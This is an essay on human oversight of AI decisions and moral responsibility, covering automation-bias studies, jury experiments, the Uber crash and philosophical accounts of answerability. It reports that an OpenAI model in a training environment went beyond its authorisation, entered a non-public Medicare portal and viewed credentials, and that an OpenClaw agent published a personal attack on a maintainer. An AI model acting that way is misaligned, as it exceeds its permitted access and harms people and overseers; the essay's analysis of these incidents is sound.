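Automation bias can be reasonable. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with reliable systems, because it then makes sense for people to focus on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. The supervisor is especially prone to this because a family that loses its income does not appear on her screen the next day, so she sees no sign that anything has gone wrong.

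One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to have software select outputs for a person to review. Suppose five of the day's 100 stops are wrong, 20 of the 100 involve lump sums, and 12 per cent of those 20 are wrong. If the software selected those 20 files, the supervisor could read them properly in two hours and might catch two or three of the five wrongful stops. She would have 77 seconds instead of 96 for each of the others, but she was already hardly reading those.

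### Seeing a bias and following it anyway

Better information does not help much if the overseer has little reason to act on it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how a chosen applicant had done.

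About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender and nationality.

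The professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, while those with the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals followed the generic system's advice as readily as the fair system's, despite the warning. The generic system's bias affected their decisions even though they did not follow either system closely. An applicant whom the system graded two points higher won only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

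These overseers could choose either applicant and could see that gender counted, but they lacked a good reason to put fairness first. Most would have earned more by always following the system, whichever one they had, and the experiment paid nothing for fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. The human resources professionals earned only 6.0 euros on average and the bankers 4.4, but a recruiter whose bonus depends on her hires is in a similar position. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, because the same person has to use the system's advice and guard against it.

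*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers could be more likely to have fitting intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying. That seems worth trying, but it would not have changed what the Joint Research Centre's professionals were paid for.

### When oversight makes a faulty system acceptable

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He thinks that such policies can do harm, for the following reasons:

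1. Governments accept algorithms that make mistakes on the understanding that a person will oversee them.
2. People generally do not catch enough of the mistakes.
3. So the presence of an overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe without making it safe.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the officials who chose it face less pressure to answer, because a person made the final decision.

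For the second premise, Green cites London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several parts of the United States often overrule an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant, and so detain more people.

An overseer can formally make a decision while having almost no role in it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* mentions a system at the health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The benefits supervisor has 80 times as long, about 96 seconds per file, but that is still too little time to read one.

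Green himself cites more encouraging evidence from an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. As the deference calculation showed, an overseer may also reduce harm even if most of her overrides are mistaken, provided that the errors she prevents are bad enough. This does not justify the judges' overrides, since the mistaken ones keep people in jail. The good cases need not undermine Green's argument, which requires only that overseers catch fewer mistakes than the people who approved the system assumed.

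An office can test whether its overseers catch mistakes. Suppose the manager adds 50 wrongful stops to the supervisor's queue over a month, makes sure none of them affects a family, and finds that she catches ten. If real mistakes are equally hard to spot, her review reduces five wrongful stops a day to four. If he then told an auditor that a human checks every decision, he would also have to say how many mistakes she misses.

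### How outsiders assign blame

When an overseer does miss something, people judge the overseer partly by what the AI system found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also read the scan and what it had found.

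| What the jurors learned about the AI system | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and a stated share of its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The harsher verdict in the last row may be fair. A radiologist whose system flags a scan has a reason to look again, and if he ignores the flag he may well be more careless than one who had no warning. But disagreeing with the system does not by itself make him careless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the system flags 18 of those and 98 of the healthy ones. Only about one flag in six is then correct, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right. Juries see only the cases where he was wrong, because those are the ones in which patients sue.

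The second and third rows are harder to defend as a measure of what he deserves. He did the same thing in both, but adding one statistic reduced the share of jurors against him from half to a third. Either the statistic is relevant to his fault and the jurors without it had too little information, or it is irrelevant and the jurors who had it were wrong to let it affect their judgment.

Blame also depends on whether the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI system's result. In a follow-up that Penn State describes in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI system had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had looked at the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent if he had looked both before and after it.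 A second look is some evidence of care, but a hospital could adopt the two-look routine to protect itself in court without knowing whether it catches more bleeds.

An AI system can also protect its overseers from blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy, and asked 2,808 people to rate how reasonable her physician's decision had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The physician had either accepted or rejected the system's advice to give a standard or a nonstandard dose. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

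| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, physicians got a better rating for the same dose if the AI system had advised it. The differences are less than a point, and among the Germans they are statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose among physicians and the standard dose among other adults. Tacconelli and colleagues instead compare accepting advice with rejecting it. They find that people rate physicians higher for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rate them about the same whether they accept or reject advice to depart from standard care.

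Participants in these experiments were asked only about the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues compared blame for humans and machines in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about pedestrians killed by cars that a human and a computer controlled together. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or computer. If both had, participants blamed the computer less than the human. That should worry overseers, because when an overseer fails to correct a system's mistake, both the overseer and the system have made one.

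### How overseers judge themselves

An overseer's own sense of responsibility also does not always match what she could have done. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those on offer. There were six actions, but for some participants an AI support system greyed out the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

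Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other. The developer's share of responsibility did not change significantly either. The abstract reports no change in the system's share, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

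Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she keeps a meaningful choice. But participants made better decisions only when the system left them a single action. This support made the drone safer and also made them feel less responsible for it.

Nobody had a meaningful choice in the last video, because every action failed. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. This may be partly because they had crashed more drones in earlier rounds through their own mistakes. Having several options may also make people feel responsible whether or not any of them would have worked. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. A benefits supervisor with two buttons may likewise feel guilty about a stop that she had no realistic chance of catching, and her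 guilt would be poor evidence that she deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame for what a technological system did, even though they had limited control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts of the accident stressed operator error.

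The death of Elaine Herzberg seems to fit that description even better. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down and had looked up only about a second before the impact. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

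The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. To avoid braking for false alarms, they had added a one-second delay before the car responded to an emergency. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's computer was driving. Vasquez got no alert until a fraction of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

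Uber knew about much of this, or could easily have found out. It had chosen the delay and switched off the automatic braking. Some months before the crash, it had cut each test car's crew from two people to one. It had video of its drivers but rarely checked it. A few days before the crash, a manager had warned executives by email that the cars were routinely having accidents.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

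Vasquez is not a clear case of a person blamed for something she could not control. Her brakes and steering wheel worked, so she had causal power. She did not need to know how the software had classified Herzberg, because she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, and police judged the crash entirely avoidable if she had been watching. Self-control is the condition most in doubt. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. Such boredom excuses some lapses, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who chose to watch a show.

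Vasquez had more control over the car than anyone else in the last five seconds before the crash, but Uber had set the conditions that made those seconds dangerous, including the length of her shifts alone with a car that usually drove itself. The Safety Board listed her distraction first among the causes, but it also named Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency.

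Elish claims both that the operator gets undeserved blame and that others escape blame they deserve. The Tempe case supports the second claim much better than the first. Vasquez was at fault, and a court dealt with her fairly leniently, but no court tried the company's part in the death. The benefits supervisor would have a stronger complaint than Vasquez, who only had to look up, because the supervisor would have had to pick out this family's file from 300.

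### Whether the threat of blame makes overseers careful

Blaming overseers may be useful even when it is a little unfair, because a supervisor who knows she won't be held responsible may stop opening files altogether. Some evidence supports this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

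But expecting to explain one's work is different from expecting punishment if it turns out badly. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, describes the incentive in Penn State's account of their work: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who fears this will order more tests that he thinks are unnecessary, and the patient will face the anxiety and part of the cost. The verdicts of Bernstein's mock jurors give some reason for this fear, but they don't show how practising radiologists behave.

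Sterz and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that accountability can both help and hinder oversight. It could make an overseer more attentive, but if she has to file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output through because she cannot think how to justify her objection. If they are right, a manager in the benefits office who demands a written reason for each override would get fewer overrides, and could mistake that for a sign that the agent has improved.

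The threat of blame also doesn't give the supervisor more time. She can still read only 80 files a day, and she may just choose the ones most likely to get her into trouble. The manager could instead pick ten of her decisions at random each day, from both confirmations and overrides, and ask her to explain them with the file open. At six minutes each, this would take an hour, so he would have to lower her quota by about 37 files.

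## Answering for harm without being at fault

A manager can ask the supervisor to explain a decision without suspecting her of anything. Whether a blameless person can owe an explanation to the people she has harmed is more contentious. Philosophers often discuss this question using a case from Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1981), in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used it to describe agent-regret, the sorrow of a person who wishes his own actions had not contributed to the harm. A passer-by who saw the accident might be just as upset, but she would not feel agent-regret.

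The philosopher Maximilian Kiener uses the case to ask about responsibility. His paper *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents it as a paradox, made up of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. One can produce a conflict of this kind as follows:

1. The driver owes the child's parents an answer for the death.
2. A person owes such an answer only for something he is morally responsible for.
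3. Nobody is morally responsible for a harm that he could neither foresee nor prevent and that reflects no flaw in his conduct.

Anyone who thinks the driver is not responsible has to explain why it would be wrong for him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The philosopher Susan Wolf calls such behaviour appalling. Kiener holds that the driver is responsible, even though he had no foresight or control and was not at fault.

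### A duty to answer that does not depend on fault

Kiener calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability. According to his *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Anyone who drives a lorry has to guard against collisions, so the driver meets both conditions. The word "strict" comes from criminal offences that need no proof of fault, such as the pollution offence that Duff mentions. But a polluter gains nothing by proving that it took every care, whereas a driver who proves this escapes blame, though he still has to answer to the parents.

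Kiener builds his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but does not, the same reason now supports doing the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver took every precaution, so in one sense he did everything he had reason to do. But the precautions were meant to keep people from harm, and a child died. Kiener thinks the next best thing for the driver is to acknowledge his part, explain what care he took and assure the parents that he did not treat their child's life lightly. A few sentences may be enough. He owes the parents this even if they already know every fact, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

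Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. A neighbour who saw the accident would also be callous to shrug and walk off, so callousness alone may not show that the driver is responsible. But the neighbour owes the parents only sympathy and perhaps a witness statement. They cannot ask her to account for her own conduct, and Kiener's two conditions explain why they can ask this of the driver.

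The benefits supervisor would be in the driver's position if she had read the whole file and nothing showed that the employer's payroll program had paid the father twice. She would be blameless for confirming the stop, but she would still have caused the family's loss. Her job was to guard against wrongful stops, so on Kiener's account she would have to answer for that loss.

### When precautions could not have helped

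David Shoemaker holds that people answer for what reflects their judgement, so he denies that the lorry driver is answerable. A driver who had been speeding could look back and find something to change, such as his habit of setting off late, but a driver who did everything right could not, and he does not endorse any reason for hitting a child. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss a further objection from Shoemaker in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. To be answerable, a person needs access to the reasons against what she did, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation itself. The driver had no such opportunity if the child ran out too late for him to brake.

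Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but thinks an earlier one is enough. The driver could check his brakes before setting off and keep to a safe speed. He had reason to do these things because he might otherwise hurt somebody, so by doing them he was already responding to the reasons against the child's death. Kiener concludes that anyone with an obligation to guard against a type of harm has had this kind of opportunity, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm that occurred.

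His reply is convincing when the precautions make the harm less likely. Careful driving reduces the chance that a child who runs into the road will die, though it cannot rule it out. But no precaution open to the supervisor would have made the loss from the payroll fault less likely. The payslips were wrong, and if she had phoned the family, they would have told her that the extra money was overtime pay. She could have prevented other wrongful stops by reading other files, and Kiener can say that these are the same type of harm. Her earlier opportunity would then have been an opportunity to help different families. It is hard to see how that gave her access to the reasons against stopping this family's payment.

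Kiener could respond by defining the type more narrowly. Baum and colleagues allow that a harm may fall outside what a person's role required her to guard against. The supervisor is exempt from answering for the payroll fault if her job is to catch the agent's errors, because the agent made none, but not if her job is to see that no family wrongly loses its payment. Her answerability would then depend on how the office wrote her job description. In such cases, it may be better to base the duty on her role alone, whether or not she had an opportunity to prevent the harm. The office assigned her to supervise the agent, and she can tell the family what she did in that role even if she never had a chance to prevent their loss.

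The quota is a bigger problem for Kiener's inference from obligation to opportunity, because an employer can give someone an obligation without the means to fulfil it. The supervisor has no time to read most of her files properly, and the manager had most of the earlier opportunity to take precautions with those, since he could have lowered the quota. If earlier opportunities make people answerable, the family should go to him first. Still, when the supervisor had no real chance to prevent the mistake, asking her to answer for it does less harm than blaming her, because answering is a much lighter burden.

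### Too many people to ask

Many people meet Kiener's two conditions when an AI system causes harm. In one of his examples, Carol, an engineer, designs a self-driving car to speed up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against crashes, and the testers, the regulators and the people who designed the warnings did too, in their own ways. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, whereas Matthias and Sparrow saw a gap.

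Kiener also denies that having more people involved leaves each with a smaller share of responsibility, following Michael Zimmerman, who rejects the picture of responsibility as a pie to be divided. As in Beckers's firing squad, someone who fires a fatal shot is not excused because others fired too. Each shooter is fully, though not solely, responsible. Kiener adds that a person is either answerable or not. Those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may be right to approach them first, but even someone who contributed very little is still answerable.

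Compensation can be divided like a pie. If the family lost 900 euros, it should get 900 euros back in total, however many people helped to cause the loss, so whatever the developer pays reduces what the office owes. Friedenberg and Halpern's method similarly divides a group's blame among its members. Explanations cannot be divided this way, because an engineer's account of how the developer tested the agent does not replace the manager's account of why he set a quota of 300.

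Under Kiener's causal condition, someone who merely guarantees an outcome, without bringing it about, is not answerable for it. If the manager reinstates every stop that the supervisor overrides, he guaranteed this stop but did not have to act, because she confirmed it. If that were his only connection with the stop, he would not be answerable for it, though he would still have to defend his practice of reinstating stops. But he also set the quota, which contributed to this stop.

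Kiener recognises that having an abundance of people who could be held answerable creates a dilemma, because holding everybody answerable is impractical but picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. The family might not want answers from everybody even if it could have them. Suppose it receives letters from the supervisor, her manager, the official who bought the agent, the designer of the screen and two of the developer's engineers. Each writes truthfully that they took reasonable care and that the mistake arose from the way the parts fitted together. The family still does not know who will prevent the same mistake from happening again.

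Baum and colleagues think that deciding the order in which people should answer is a solvable governance problem. However, they leave aside deployments where several people oversee a system, and the order is hardest to settle in those cases. The benefits office could appoint one person to collect everybody's account and give the family a single explanation. That person would need the power, perhaps through the contract, to make engineers at another company reply. Otherwise, the explanation would be incomplete.

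Kiener also suggests that if people reliably answered to one another, it would be unclear why anyone still needed blame, unless the answers revealed a fault. This may be right about the payroll fault. It is less persuasive when people give polite and complete answers but have strong reasons to hide a fault, because an investigator who can threaten consequences may learn things the family would never hear.

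### Volunteering, entanglement and living with the gap

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander agree in advance, as a condition of her post, to take the blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons did. There would then always be someone to punish, but agreeing to be blamed does not make a person blameworthy. If the commander took every care, people who resent her are mistaken about what she did, even though she accepted the blame in advance. Carelessness would make her blameworthy even without the agreement.

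Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, defends a power to take responsibility that avoids this difficulty, because it makes a person answerable without changing whether she is to blame. He compares it to promising, which also creates an obligation simply because someone declares that she is taking it on. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens's commander, a person can do this after the harm. She must have been involved in building or using the system, because the family would find it odd, or even insulting, if a stranger claimed responsibility for their loss.

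The strongest objection to this power, as Kiener acknowledges, is that people cannot create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. He can reply that, under strict answerability, the manager at the benefits office was already answerable, along with many others. By stepping forward, the manager gives the family permission to hold him to it, so it is no longer unfair for them to single him out. But nobody has to volunteer, and the people with the most to explain may be the least willing. An office could deal with this by making answering for such harm part of somebody's job. That would be fairer than the commander's bargain, because the person in that job would agree to explain and apologise, but not to accept blame for things that were not her fault.

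Trystan Goetze argued in a 2022 paper on the responsibility gap that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, and so should take responsibility for harm the systems cause even if they are not to blame for it. Similarly, a mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window will probably apologise and offer to pay, even if she watched him as closely as anyone could. This argument applies better to the developer's engineers than to the supervisor, because the engineers made the agent and chose what it learned from, while the supervisor may only have been assigned to check it.

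Peter Königs argued in the same year that people who warn of responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when they occur and why they would be bad. An office that repaid families quickly and corrected its agent might lose little if it never found a culprit. A lack of explanations is harder to dismiss. If nobody tells the father why the payment stopped, he does not know what to write in an appeal, or whether the same thing will happen the next time his employer owes him back pay.

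### What the supervisor can tell the family

Coeckelbergh defends the family's claim to an explanation. He calls the people a decision affects "responsibility patients", and he treats their claim as separate from the usual argument for explainable AI, which is that overseers need to understand a system to act responsibly. If the people affected cannot ask for reasons, someone else can ask on their behalf, as a caseworker might for a family that speaks little English. Coeckelbergh also wants humans to do the explaining, and he thinks a system's explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person give one.

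The supervisor's task is more manageable than it sounds because, as Coeckelbergh points out, people rarely give or expect a complete causal history. He would ask no more of people who use AI than of anyone else. They should explain what the listener needs to know. He recommends asking those affected what that is, and the family is unlikely to ask about the agent's weights.

Suppose nobody can work out why the agent read the father's back pay as salary. Baum and colleagues hold that the people affected are still entitled to an answer. The supervisor could truthfully write: "The system recommended stopping your payment, and I confirmed it without opening your payslip. I have now read it. It shows back pay, so your monthly income was below the limit and we were wrong to stop the payment. We do not know why the system read it as salary. You will have the missing money on Friday."

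Her letter leaves out the agent's calculation but answers most of what the family would ask. She can write it because a person can check a payslip against the income limit to see whether the family's income justified a stop, even though what caused the agent to recommend one is hidden in the network.

She would mislead the family if she presented a reason she found afterwards as the agent's own. Suppose the stop was correct, and she goes back to the file, finds that the family's income was too high and tells them so. That would be a good reason for the stop, but it might have played no part in what the agent did. She also can't safely pass on the one-line reason from her screen as the agent's own, since models' explanations often leave out what drove their answers. She could instead write that the office has since checked the file and finds the income too high.

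The supervisor would have much less to say if the agent applied no rule and instead scored families for fraud risk by combining hundreds of small signals, none of which would justify stopping a payment alone. She could tell a family its score and how often such scores are wrong, but she could give them no reason to think they had done anything wrong. Coeckelbergh suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation where decisions are so fast and numerous that people always ask "Why?" too late. He has military systems and high-frequency trading in mind. A benefits office is under less pressure than either, and it could continue the payment until an official has found a reason to stop it that she can state and defend.

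### OpenAI's answer to Australia

In 2026 OpenAI had to answer to the Australian government after one of its models entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, from the Portuguese business news site Dinheiro Vivo, the model was in an internal training and evaluation environment, where its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had difficulty finding the figures, it went beyond what anyone had authorised. It got into non-public parts of a government system, ran commands, looked at internal files, credentials and statistics, and saved files there.

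According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the model reached the non-public statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches of government websites later that month. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology.

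OpenAI therefore notified the Australian government 84 days after the model got in. For much of that time, the company did not know about the breach and so could not answer for it, though it may be responsible for failing to notice it. The rest of the delay, between 10 and 40 days, is harder to defend because OpenAI by then knew about a breach that the government was still unaware of.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explained that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. But Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, had a system to protect, so waiting was less sensible than it would have been if the agency had only needed to understand what had happened. A model had looked at credentials on that system, and the agency could have changed them the same day without knowing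 why. OpenAI could have sent a short warning at once and a fuller account later. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to do this, even when it has only partial information.

OpenAI has since been quicker. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. It could do so because it now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they aren't meant to. How quickly a company can answer for harm therefore depends partly on what it chose to monitor beforehand.

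OpenAI's answer shows that a company can explain what the task was, where the model got stuck and what it did next without anyone interpreting the model's weights. Finding such incidents is still expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, with help from its own models.

OpenAI's statement about patients is less clear. The Straits Times reports OpenAI as saying the model accessed no personal health records, while Dinheiro Vivo reports only that OpenAI found no evidence of such access. A company can find no evidence of access because there was none or because its records are incomplete. Patients would need to know which records OpenAI checked and whether those records would have shown any access.

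OpenAI also sent its first message to the wrong people, or at least to too few. Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A security team can change passwords, but ministers also needed to know because they are the ones who answer to the public for a breach of the national health system.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the inquiry, which disappointed those who wanted the company's most prominent person to face questions. His apology might have meant more to the Australian public, but Kwon was senior enough to apologise for OpenAI and commit it to new procedures. An engineer from the evaluation team could not have done that, but could probably have told the committee more about how the model got out. A committee that wants both knowledge and authority may have to call two witnesses.

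OpenAI is unlike the blameless lorry driver, since Kwon admitted that its response was "not good enough". But its duty to tell Services Australia did not depend on that admission. Even if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution and the model had still got into the portal, the agency would have needed the warning just as soon.

Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, describe answerability as certain people's power to demand an answer. Services Australia could not use such a power while it did not know there was anything to ask about, and Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach might never have come to light. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and some of those organisations may also have been unaware. When only one side knows that something has gone wrong, that side has to speak first. The family in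 the benefits case will notice at once that its payment has stopped. If the office later lets the agent set amounts as well, a family that gets 40 euros a month too little may never notice, and will depend on the office to write to them.

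## Whether the AI system itself can be held responsible

In the benefits office, the AI agent may have been the one that knew something was wrong and did not speak up. In the version with a confidence score, the agent had marked its reading of the father's payslip as doubtful and found no second wage record, but recommended the stop anyway. A human clerk who did that without telling the supervisor would get much of the blame. Most philosophers would not blame the agent, so it seems to bear no responsibility even though it knew the most about the doubt.

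### The case for blaming the agent

One can argue for the opposite view as follows:

1. The agent had information showing that the stop was doubtful.
2. The agent selected the stop, and no person told it to.
3. The agent responds to reasons, since a different payslip would have led to a different recommendation.
4. Anyone who has the relevant information, selects an act and responds to reasons is responsible for the act.
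5. Therefore, the agent is responsible for recommending the stop.

The first premise holds only in the version with the low confidence score, not in those with the payroll fault or the unsent test report.

The agent may have had no better option than the stop it selected. If its designers allowed only two outputs, "continue" and "stop", it could not recommend a stop and also ask for a check. A clerk whose form had only those two options could still have asked a supervisor in person for a check.

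The claim about reasons is ambiguous. Rerunning the case with a different payslip shows that the agent responds to evidence about income. Blame seems to require a response to moral reasons too, such as the fact that a wrongful stop leaves children hungry. The office could test for this by adding to the file that the family has a baby and no savings, then seeing whether the agent becomes more likely to ask for a check. A modern language model might well pass this test, but so would a simple program that asks for a check whenever a file mentions a baby.

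The fourth premise is the weakest. A spam filter has information about an email, selects a folder for it and responds to changes in the wording, but nobody holds the filter responsible for misfiling a wedding invitation.

### What the agent may lack

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets a stricter standard. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it has moral agency, the capacity to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgements. It must also have the information needed to assess its choices, or reasonable access to that information, and control which option it takes. List thinks early AI systems came nowhere near this standard, but he sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent a system from meeting it.

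One sign of moral agency is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls conversability. People can challenge a conversable entity with moral reasons, and it can justify itself in reply. List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system was truly conversable. Current language models can discuss the ethics of stopping a family's income at length, but this is a sign of moral agency only if the discussion also affects what they do.

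A case from early 2026 shows how hard this is to judge. An agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a person's behalf, submitted code to a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. It later posted an apology and immediately went back to submitting code elsewhere. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, treat the continued submissions as evidence that the agent could not learn from consequences. The evidence is weak because the agent had apologised for the attack, not for submitting code.

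Memory is a more serious problem, because people who accept a reproach are expected to remember it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a language model often keeps nothing from one use to the next unless developers build a system around it that carries information over. The supervisor might persuade the benefits agent on Monday that lump sums need a second look, and find on Tuesday that it has no record of the conversation.

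Other philosophers think the AI system lacks the feelings that blame requires. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma holds that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that machines would qualify as moral agents even if they had the relevant knowledge and control.

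How much an AI system's feelings matter depends on what blame is for. Blame meant to improve behaviour could work on a system that feels nothing. But the family may also want whoever harmed them to recognise what losing the money meant. On Strawson's view of resentment, an agent with neither goodwill nor contempt for the family gives them nothing to resent. Nobody has shown conclusively whether AI systems have experiences, so Himma's test leaves some doubt about whether the agent can be held responsible. If the agent could suffer, the office would also have to justify making it suffer.

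Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, focuses on how people hold others responsible rather than on expanding the idea of agency to include machines. Parents, for example, scold a toddler who is not yet fully responsible, partly so that he will become responsible. Tigard thinks people can similarly use sanctions to hold machines responsible in a limited way. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

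His proposal gives developers a reason to correct their agents, but they already had one. It does little for the family, because a corrected agent may read the next payslip properly without acknowledging that it wronged anyone.

### Companies as a precedent

Courts regularly fine companies, even though companies, like AI systems, don't feel shame. List bases his case for holding AI systems responsible on this comparison. He describes organisations as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

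Pettit's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the nearly 200 deaths. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed that gap. A well-organised company can meet his conditions because its ethics committees and compliance departments allow it to consider an objection and change what it does.

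List argues that an AI system, like a company, can be a separate agent whose actions are not simply those of the people who made it. Parents do a lot to shape their children, but they are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. List acknowledges that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist. This difference makes an AI system more separate from its makers than a company is from its members.

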